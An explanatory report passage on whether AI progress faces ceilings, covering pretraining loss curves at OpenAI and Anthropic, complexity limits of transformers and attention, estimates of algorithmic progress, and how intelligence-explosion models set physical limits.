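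The shape could also be partly a measurement error, as the researcher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, perhaps without correcting for the change, and that OpenAI admits the code sample was small. The tokenizer can't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed it again.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic used its own test text and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The loss on this text fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for the three Sonnet models, then to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. An unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.225.

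机器之心 describes this curve as much steeper in 2026, but that depends on which models are counted. Among released models, the loss fell by about 0.02 a year up to April 2026 and by 0.02 to 0.03 a year after that. Loss fell faster among the three unreleased models, by 0.013 between August and November, but that is a short period for judging a trend.

Neither curve flattens at its end, and Raschka is right that this counts against a plateau in pretraining. It is weaker evidence about the supply of text. Both charts plot loss against time, so they don't separate the effects of new text, synthetic data, larger models and better algorithms. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training computation instead. That would help, but testing the data wall would also require knowing how many unique tokens each model was trained on.

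### What loss leaves out

Pachocki proposed that each lab should stop at agreed levels of loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go further. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for such a limit, mainly because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models are the best illustration. The losses here are OpenAI's, and the scores are from Anthropic's capability index:

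| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The first four models have almost the same loss, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest. Yet o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained heavily with reinforcement learning, are well ahead of GPT-4.5 in capability. A limit on loss would therefore have prevented GPT-4.5 but not o3. Kaplan concludes, in a passage Faisal quotes, that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

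Kaplan has two further objections. Because customers don't pay for low loss, a lab could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how it ends pretraining. And a cap on pretraining would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

Capability also doesn't always keep pace with improvements in loss. OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times faster in 2026, but broad capability indices did not speed up to match. METR has since suggested a reason, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. Models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens on a task, and loss doesn't measure that skill. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. If it is right, a model could come very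 close to the lowest possible loss on predicting text and still improve by making better use of a long answer.

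## Do transformers have a ceiling, and would other algorithms share it?

METR's hypothesis concerns how much models gain from producing more tokens. Theorists have proved related results about what a transformer can compute with and without written steps, and about how fast a computer can run its attention. These results are much more exact than Dettmers's claim that the transformer is close to optimal, but some of them depend on unproven assumptions, one of which turned out to be false in October 2026.

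### What one pass can compute

A transformer produces each token in a *forward pass*, which sends the input through a fixed number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a single forward pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if a circuit can solve it in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input. The number of gates in the circuit may grow with the input's length, but no faster than some power of that length.

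TC⁰ includes sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers. It probably excludes problems in which each step depends on the one before. One example is Horn-clause satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C" contains a contradiction. Finding a contradiction may take a chain of deductions as long as the list, but a transformer has the same number of layers however long the list is. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) gives two more examples, solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence.

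The theorem assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the model, measured in bits, grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. This condition matters little, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice. The bigger assumption is that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows as some power of the input's length. Researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it. All three problems are among the hardest in P, so the theorem excludes them only if the two classes differ.

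Even if the exclusions hold, they mean only that no single transformer can handle lists of rules of every length in one pass. A large enough transformer could still handle every list of up to 1,000 rules. The theorem also doesn't determine what a model will learn. When a model gets a long multiplication wrong in one pass, TC⁰ is not the reason, because suitable weights exist and training has failed to find them.

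### Writing out the steps

In a *chain of thought*, a model writes intermediate results and reads them back, so every token it writes adds another pass through all the layers. The computational power this adds depends on how many tokens the model may write before answering. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Tokens written first | What the model can compute | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
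| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ | Horn-clause satisfiability, if P is larger than TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | At most what takes about n² time and memory proportional to n | Recognising every context-free language, if that takes more than about n² time |
| Up to a power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Perfect play in chess on boards of any size |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can | Turing's halting problem |

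The rules of a context-free language allow nesting, like the brackets in computer code. The results for limited numbers of tokens come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes how an unlimited chain can simulate any computer by using the written tokens to track the machine's memory. A transformer that can write enough tokens therefore has no ceiling of its own on what it can compute. It can't play perfect chess on ever larger boards in polynomial time, but no computer can.

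A proof about one pass therefore implies little about a system that reasons at length. A processor also does very little in one clock cycle, but a computer can do a great deal in an hour. A system with tools needs even less from each pass, because the model can write a short program and leave the long chain of steps to an ordinary processor.

Writing out the steps takes time. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a transformer can carry out r steps of a simple computer by writing about r tokens, and that with an input of length n, r tokens can never do the work of more than roughly r² + n² steps. At 100 tokens per second, a million tokens take almost three hours, while an ordinary processor performs a million simple operations in about a millisecond. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* also warns that some of the chains its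 theorems allow are probably too long to run with a large model.

Other designs probably share the transformer's limit on what it can compute in a single pass. Developers can train transformers at great scale because the network processes all the words of a text at once, but a computation done all at once can't contain a long chain of dependent steps. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* attributes the limit to this parallelism and predicts similar restrictions on any massively scaled model, "transformer or otherwise". A network that worked through a text strictly one step at a time could avoid them, but it would be much slower to train. The limit therefore belongs to a paradigm broader than the transformer, and switching to another parallel design would not remove it. Chain of thought avoids the limit without a new design, since pretraining still runs in parallel and the model works step by step only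 when it answers.

### What attention costs

To weigh words against one another, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token, a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. The output for token i is an average of all the values:

output = Σⱼ exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ⱼ) **v**ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ⱼ)

The product **q**ᵢ·**k**ⱼ measures how relevant token j is to token i, and the exponential gives the best matches most of the weight. With n tokens there are n² scores, so a text twice as long takes four times as much computation. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) calls this growth a bottleneck for tasks such as writing code across a whole repository.

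Attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length, but this matters only for long texts. In a standard layer of width w (the number of values that represent each token), applying the weights takes about 24w² FLOP per token, and attention to n earlier tokens takes about 4nw. The two are equal when n is 6w, or about 49,000 tokens for a width of 8,192. With a million tokens of context, attention takes about 20 times as much computation as applying the weights.

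Engineers have made attention faster, but its running time still grows as n². FlashAttention, a widely used program, computes attention exactly but moves less data to and from memory. According to *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025), Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed in 2023 that whether any program can avoid n² growth depends on how large the numbers in the queries and keys are. If the numbers are small, the scores are all similar, so a short polynomial can approximate the exponential, and the computer can sum over the keys once for all queries. If the numbers are large, almost all the weight goes to the best match, so computing attention essentially means finding the best-matching key for every query. Alman and Song proved that this takes nearly n² time if the *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH), a standard assumption about a different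 problem, is true.

The result leaves some room for faster algorithms. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) points out that the earlier proofs rule out only very accurate approximations, which left open whether a rougher answer could be computed much faster. The proofs also assume that the query and key vectors get longer as the text does. For vectors of fixed length d, Huang and Chen found an algorithm whose time grows as n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1)), where n is the number of tokens and ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. That is nearly linear when d is 2 or 3, but for a typical length of 128 the exponent is 1.97. With a million tokens, the algorithm would do about a third less work than n², but only if its overheads were negligible, which is unlikely.

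### What a cheaper design gives up

A hardness result for attention applies only to models that compute attention. A *state-space model* instead keeps a fixed-size summary, called the state, and updates it after each token. The work per token is constant, so a text twice as long takes only twice as much work.

In exchange, a state-space model loses exact recall. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token and can look any of them up later. A state-space model has to update its state before the question arrives, so a phone number on page 3 that looked unimportant may be gone by page 500. Some loss is unavoidable, because a state of S bits can distinguish at most 2^S texts. But this absolute limit is loose. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so a state of 100 million bits could in principle store about six million arbitrary tokens exactly. How much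 of a text a real model retains depends far more on training than on this limit.

Hybrid models use attention in some layers and state-space layers for the rest. If one layer in four has attention, the stored keys and values shrink to a quarter, and so does the quadratic part of the computation. For a layer width of 8,192 and a million tokens of context, the computation per token would fall by a factor of about 3.5, assuming that the new layers need no more computation than the old ones without attention. The total computation still grows with the square of the text's length. The limit on a single pass also remains if developers train the state-space layers in parallel, because the argument from parallelism applies to them too.

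### Bounds that people only believed

The theorem about TC⁰ and the bound on attention both depend on a belief that certain problems are hard. Multiplication shows how such beliefs can fail. The method taught in school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps for numbers with n digits. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov thought no method could beat this limit, but in 1960 a 23-year-old student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found one in less than a week (Antipov, 2026, *Один трюк с алгеброй может ускорить все вычисления в мире*).

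Scientific American explains the trick with 12 × 34. The school method needs four small products: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. But the two middle products appear only as a sum, and Karatsuba got that sum from a single multiplication:

- 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 4 = 8.
- (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21, and 21 − 3 − 8 = 10, which is the sum of the middle products.
- 100 × 3 + 10 × 10 + 8 = 408.

That makes three multiplications instead of four. For long numbers, the computer splits each number in half and applies the trick again to every smaller product, so the number of steps grows as n^1.585 instead of n². For numbers with a million digits, that is about three billion steps instead of a trillion.

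Later methods were faster still because they used the Fourier transform, which turns the digits of each number into a form that a computer can multiply point by point. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that n log n steps would be enough, and Harvey and van der Hoeven eventually found such an algorithm in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Most experts thought no faster algorithm was possible. Then in October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is a small positive constant. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, remarked that this result, unlike most of the other surprising ones OpenAI released with it, had not been expected to be true.

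Programming languages such as Python still use Karatsuba's method to multiply large integers, but the 2026 algorithm is *galactic*, meaning it is faster only on inputs too large to exist in practice. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) applies the word to most of the algorithms AI has recently discovered.

A belief about a bound may also be too optimistic. Most of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication, which takes n³ steps by the ordinary method for matrices with n rows. According to *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), theorists had slowly lowered the exponent to 2.371339 by 2024, and an AI-based optimizer from Google DeepMind lowered it to 2.371177 in August 2026. Many expected it to reach 2 eventually. In October, an algorithm from OpenAI lowered it to 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*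 (Maier, 2026) describes a November preprint in which OpenAI argues that 9/4 is also the lowest possible exponent. A computer has checked only part of the proof. If the proof holds, 9/4 is an absolute limit, but one that still allows large savings in theory. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n^(9/4) is a thousand times smaller than n³, though a large enough constant factor in the algorithm would cancel that advantage. The limit would apply to matrix multiplication and not to AI in general, since another design might need fewer or smaller matrix multiplications.

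### How little a broken bound can change

In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two other long-standing assumptions among theorists, using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. The first was that no algorithm could do much better than n² steps on the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The second was that it takes about n³ steps to solve the all-pairs-shortest-paths (APSP) problem, which asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points.

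Theorists had already shown that a fast way to find triangles in certain networks would also speed up solving both problems. Finding these triangles requires computing only some of the entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Claude's algorithm adapts a matrix-multiplication method from 1982 to skip operations needed only for the other entries. Researchers had worked out the links between these problems as evidence that they were all hard. When one problem turned out to be easier than expected, the same links meant that many others were easier too. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) calls the lower bounds that relied on the two assumptions "vacuous", although the links remain correct.

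The gains in speed are tiny:

| | 3SUM | Shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
| Old exponent | 2 | 3 |
| New exponent | 1.9992 | 2.9995 |
| Work saved when n is a million | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| n at which the work halves | about 10³⁷⁶ | about 10⁶⁰² |

The savings are calculated without constant factors, which would probably cancel them out. Better algorithms may follow, but so far the discovery has affected theorists' beliefs far more than computing speed.

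### What remains of the bound on attention

SETH, the assumption behind Alman and Song's result, was disproved in the same month. It concerns the problem of deciding whether a formula made of clauses such as "A or not B or C" has some choice of true and false for its variables that satisfies every clause. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, and SETH says that as clauses get longer, no algorithm can do much better than trying them all. OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that beat this limit for clauses of any fixed length. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2^O(n log log n/√log n), whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

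The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is an even more extreme case of a bound being refuted without practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes a simpler refutation that appeared within a month.

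A proof that attention is slow if SETH is true establishes nothing if SETH is false, though its conclusion may still be right. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) point out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the statements SETH implied are not false just because SETH is. One of them is the *orthogonal vectors* conjecture. It says that, given n lists of zeros and ones, finding two with no 1 in the same position takes close to n² time, about as long as comparing every pair. Huang and Chen report that this conjecture alone implies that computing attention accurately takes nearly quadratic time whenever queries and keys get longer with the text, however slowly.

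The conjecture is still open. In *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, Chukhin (2026) notes that the new algorithms for formulas are not known to break it, and proves a version of it for simple circuits with a fixed number of layers. The proof is some evidence for the conjecture, but not strong evidence, because theorists had similar proofs for 3SUM in restricted models of computation, and Claude's algorithm succeeded by working outside those models. The other support for the conjecture is mainly decades of failed attempts to do better, which was also the main reason to believe the assumption about 3SUM. A version of the conjecture would also gain support from the hypothesis that formulas with clauses of unlimited length need about 2ⁿ time, but Brunner and colleagues say that hypothesis is still open too.

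If the orthogonal vectors conjecture were also refuted, attention would not necessarily become faster to compute. A fast algorithm for attention would find the best matches quickly, but Huang and Chen say it is unknown whether faster matching would speed up attention when queries and keys are long. Even if it did, an improvement as small as the one for 3SUM would save about 1% of the work on a text of a million tokens.

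## What does past algorithmic progress say about the room left?

The bounds on attention limit how fast a computer can carry out one operation. *Algorithmic progress* is usually a broader term for any improvement, including better data, that lets a model reach the same performance with less training computation. The rate of past progress doesn't establish how much room is left, although published estimates of it are high enough to suggest plenty. Much of the measured rate may also come from a few large changes of method.

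### How fast algorithms have improved

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), the standard historical estimate, compares hundreds of language models and estimates how much less computation the later ones needed for the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives the result as a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, with efficiency doubling every eight months. These figures don't quite match, since 22,000-fold over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year and doubling every eight months is 2.8-fold. Physical computation grew by about seven orders of magnitude over roughly the same period and algorithmic efficiency by a little over four, so computation contributed more.

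Developers were increasing computation and improving algorithms at the same time, so it is hard to tell which made the later models better. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the estimated gain by about a factor of ten.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* arrives at about sixfold a year by a different method. It starts from a score S for each model's capability and assumes that

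S = k ln F + b

where F is training computation in FLOP, k is how much capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The researchers looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share their algorithms and data, so b is the same for all of them and the differences between large and small models reveal k, which averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from computation alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much. The total score at the frontier rose by 0.55 a year, so algorithms account for slightly more than half of it.

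The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. It is fourfold a year with Llama 2's k and twentyfold with Llama 3.1's, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The increase from 2.8-fold to sixfold also does not show that progress sped up, because the two figures are based on different measures. In 2024, Ho's team measured how well models predict text, while the newer figure comes from test scores, which also reflect training after pretraining.

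The most recent claim comes from a company insider, Kaplan, who wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the fact that most Claude models of 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than ten times the computation used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. If these models had followed the usual trend for notable models, 4.1-fold growth a year, they would have used about 70 times as much as GPT-4, so something other than computation must have contributed much of their improvement over it.

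A cap on training computation doesn't measure efficiency. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said much of the recent gain came from better algorithms and not only from more computation, which remains an important foundation for research. The cap of 10²⁶ FLOP also applies only to most of this year's Claude models. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

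### What happens when researchers take the improvements out

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold gain. They began with *ablation* experiments on a small transformer, replacing one part at a time with its older equivalent and measuring how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. They tested the parts that had changed most, such as the way the model marks word order and the rule for adjusting its weights. Most of the newer parts reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

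The improvements also overlapped. One of them was replacing the older LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, with a transformer. The separate efficiency gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. This is some support for Dettmers's claim that ideas in the same area overlap.

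Other researchers' estimates add a factor of about three for better data, 1.6 for better tokenizers and two for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. This brings the total to 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 to explain.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for it in the way efficiency changes with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, all with fewer than 30 million weights, and fitted a curve to the best loss L that each design reached with computation C:

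L − 1.9 = A / C^α

The 1.9 is the estimated irreducible loss. The exponent α, which sets how quickly the rest of the loss falls, was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, so the advantage of transformers grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. A transformer without its later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the refinements saved about the same share of computation at every scale.

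The other change whose benefit grows with scale corrected the rule for dividing extra computation between a larger model and more text. In 2020, a team led by the same Jared Kaplan advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The difference mattered little at the small scales Kaplan's team had tested. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule reduces the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and by a factor of more than 100 at 10²⁶ FLOP.

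Extrapolated to that 2023 scale, the gains multiply as follows:

| Change | Gain | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.5 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Unexplained | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| Ho's 2024 estimate | 22,000 | 4.3 |

The first three rows together give a 3,360-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude, to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. On the same measure, the two changes account for about 72% of the 22,000-fold gain the researchers set out to explain.

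The figure of 352 is fragile because it depends on extending two curves about five OOMs beyond the largest experiments, where a small error in the slopes becomes a large one. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the reconstructed gain would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, although the two changes would still account for most of it. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the curve predicts. The study is more reliable at the scale of 2017, where it puts the transformer's advantage at 77-fold, compared with the 60-fold that Ho's team had estimated.

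Better data could account for much of the unexplained factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of the reconstruction because they thought the estimates were too uncertain. The 12-fold gain that Patel and Han found covers a different period and is based on test scores instead of loss.

### How a gain can grow without a new idea

A made-up example shows how *scale-dependent improvement* affects these measurements. Suppose an old and a new method have the same loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Beyond that point, the reducible part of the loss falls with an exponent of 0.05 for the old method and 0.06 for the new one. To match the new method at x times 10¹⁸ FLOP, the old method needs x^(0.06/0.05), or x^1.2, times 10¹⁸ FLOP. The new method therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor of x^0.2, which grows with scale.

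| Training run with the new method | Old method needs | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 0.4-fold (a loss) |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP | none |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.5-fold |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 25-fold |

Suppose a laboratory adopts the new method at 10²⁰ FLOP, discovers nothing more, and expands its training runs 4.1-fold a year. After about eight years its runs reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and the measured gain over the old method has risen from 2.5-fold to 25-fold. Anyone who compared its models with the old method would report that algorithms were improving by about a third every year, but this improvement would stop if the laboratory stopped expanding its runs.

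The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which older method one chooses as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but the same models show no growth relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient.

Forethought's note on physical limits estimated the headroom in software and in chips separately and added the two. If a large part of algorithmic progress depends on bigger training runs, the two kinds of headroom can't be independent. A limit on chips, power or money would then also reduce the algorithmic gains developers could make before reaching it.

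### What a smooth trend contains

On a logarithmic scale, the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 look like a steady line. If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, that period includes a change of paradigm, from the LSTM to the transformer. Forecasters who extend the line are therefore assuming either that a comparable change will happen again or that training runs will keep growing enough to increase the gains from earlier changes.

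This weakens the argument from a ceiling, since a successor did arrive during the period that people use to measure normal progress. But it doesn't support confident extrapolation either. The Chinchilla correction was a better way to use transformers, not a new paradigm, so there was only one successor in eleven years, which is too few to predict when the next will arrive. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reasonably concludes only that scale-dependence is weak evidence against inferring future algorithmic progress from the past.

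Something similar seems to have happened since 2023 with the move to reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. Extrapolating the capability trend in September 2024, just before these models spread, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. In late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running forum thread, that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-off acceleration from reinforcement learning at different times. If so, the industry's curve looks smoother than either company's, and part of the apparent continuing acceleration is one company catching up.

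Patel and Han used transformers throughout their experiments, so their results allow a rough estimate of progress without a new paradigm. Their 3.7-fold gain from better designs and training methods over six years comes to about 24% a year, or about 1.9-fold a year with better data included. Both rates are far below sixfold, though they leave out reinforcement learning, and small experiments miss a good deal. Patel and Han think the main benefit of work on model design was making very large runs possible, by preventing failures that do not occur in small ones.

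Small experiments also tend to exclude the methods most likely to need scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* tested only algorithms that were affordable to run, which ruled out a full mixture-of-experts model. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test one either, and instead used a constant twofold gain from other studies.

### Davidson's reply

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software on a fixed stock of chips, rely on estimates of how fast algorithms have improved. If growing training runs inflated those estimates, the forecasts are too high, since training runs could not grow much during such an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure progress over a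 few months or a year rather than against a method from 2012.

Davidson illustrates this with a hypothetical company that trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

- The natural calculation asks how much computation the 2025 algorithms would need to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10²⁶ FLOP, the new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient.
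- The corrected calculation first trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match *that* model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

The correction matters, but it doesn't turn fast progress into slow progress. Measuring frequently limits the inflation because the company keeps updating the method it compares against. In a year without discoveries, the old and new algorithms are the same, so the measured gain is zero however much the training runs grow. In a year with a discovery, the measured saving is inflated by only that year's growth. With the exponents of 0.05 and 0.06 from the earlier example, tripling the size of the run inflates the saving by a factor of 3^0.2, or about 1.25.

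This answers the worry about inflated measurements well if companies do measure this way, but Davidson says that this is a guess about where rumours of tenfold gains a year come from. The reply also doesn't apply to public estimates that span a decade, such as the 22,000-fold one, and it doesn't show how many of the new algorithms researchers would have discovered without larger experiments.

To settle the size of the effect, a company would need to publish data on two successive generations of models: the scaling curve of the old algorithms, and the performance of the new ones at both the old and the new amount of computation. Outsiders could then do both calculations and compare them. Davidson wants companies to release figures of this kind. Companies usually keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons, although Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 was a step toward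 releasing such figures. *Rosetta Stone* had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale, so it assumed that it doesn't.

### From a rate to a distance

If algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient after 2012, the methods of 2012 had at least that much room for improvement. This doesn't show how much room is left now. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, developers would reach a ceiling 100 times above today's efficiency in about two and a half years, and one a million times above it in less than eight. The measurements made so far could look the same with either ceiling.

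The rate of past progress can't tell us when progress will reach a limit unless we have an independent estimate of that limit. Chip designers have the Landauer limit and models of the limits of particular technologies, such as CMOS. Algorithms have no accepted counterpart, because nobody knows the least computation that could produce a given ability. Slow progress also isn't reliable evidence that a limit is near. For example, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years before it fell sharply in 2026.

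*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains why test scores that level off are a poor sign of a ceiling. A score can't exceed 100%, so it has to flatten eventually even if the model keeps improving. Suppose an answer takes T tokens and a single wrong token spoils it. If L is the reducible loss per token, the chance of a correct answer is e^(−LT), and when errors are rare the error rate is close to LT. Halving the error rate then means halving L, which takes about 90 times as much computation under the Chinchilla scaling law. A model that went from 90% to 95% to 97.5% would gain five points and then two and a half, although each step took the same multiple of computation and halved the error rate.

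Which measure matters depends on the use. Fogelson and colleagues compare a programmer who checks a model's code after every short task with one who wants the model to work alone for as long as possible. The first programmer would hardly notice if the model's success rate on each task rose from 99% to 99.9%. But if a project consists of many such tasks in a row, that improvement allows it to be about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

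A better warning sign would be a decline in the gains that Davidson's corrected calculation measures. If a company's new algorithms brought a 2.5-fold gain one year, 1.8-fold the next and 1.3-fold the year after, while it put at least as much effort into research, it would be running out of ways to improve its methods at that scale. Another sign would be if error rates on tests with reliable answers stopped falling even on a logarithmic scale.

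If very different designs had the same scaling exponent, that would also suggest a limit that isn't specific to one paradigm. This has arguably already happened with refinements of the transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues removed some of them, the exponent changed only from 0.093 to 0.089. Some theorists think the exponent depends mostly on the data, in which case new designs may shift the curve without steepening it. The LSTM's exponent of 0.067 on the same data is evidence against the strongest version of that view.

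These signs all concern one paradigm, and a researcher who saw them in LSTMs in 2016 would have learned nothing about the transformer, which appeared a year later. Failed attempts to find a successor are also weak evidence if the experiments are small. In the made-up example, the new method needs two and a half times as much computation as the old one at 10¹⁶ FLOP, so a laboratory that tested it only at that scale would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the same possibility for real algorithms. If they are right, a limit on computation would also make better methods harder to find, and a field that had only stopped building larger models could appear to have run out of ideas.

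## How do models of an intelligence explosion set the ceiling?

Anyone who models an *intelligence explosion* has to put a number on the limit of algorithms, even though nobody knows it. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an explosion in 1965. A machine that was better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a still better one, and so on. In the simplest equations for this process, ability becomes infinite by a certain date if research is productive enough. Since real ability can't become infinite, modellers add a ceiling, and their forecasts depend partly on how high they set it.

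### Room in software, chips and energy

In March 2025, Forethought estimated how far AI could progress before reaching "effective physical limits", leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. The estimates are in orders of magnitude of effective compute:

| Source of room | OOMs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 5 to match human learning, plus 4 to 10 beyond it |
| Chip technology, current paradigm | 2 | The 200-fold ceiling for CMOS |
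| Chip technology, near the Landauer limit | 6 | 10 erasures per FLOP |
| Chip production, energy from Earth | 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy |
| Chip production, all the sun's energy | 14 | The same, times a billion |

With the higher figure for chip technology, the total is 23 OOMs on Earth and 32 with all of the sun's energy.

The figures for chip production are based on energy. Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could also increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these give a 300,000-fold increase, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 5. The sun's output is a physical fact, but giving AI 10% to 30% of all electricity is an assumption about economics and politics. The figures for chip technology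 also combine physics with other assumptions, since only the Landauer limit comes from physics.

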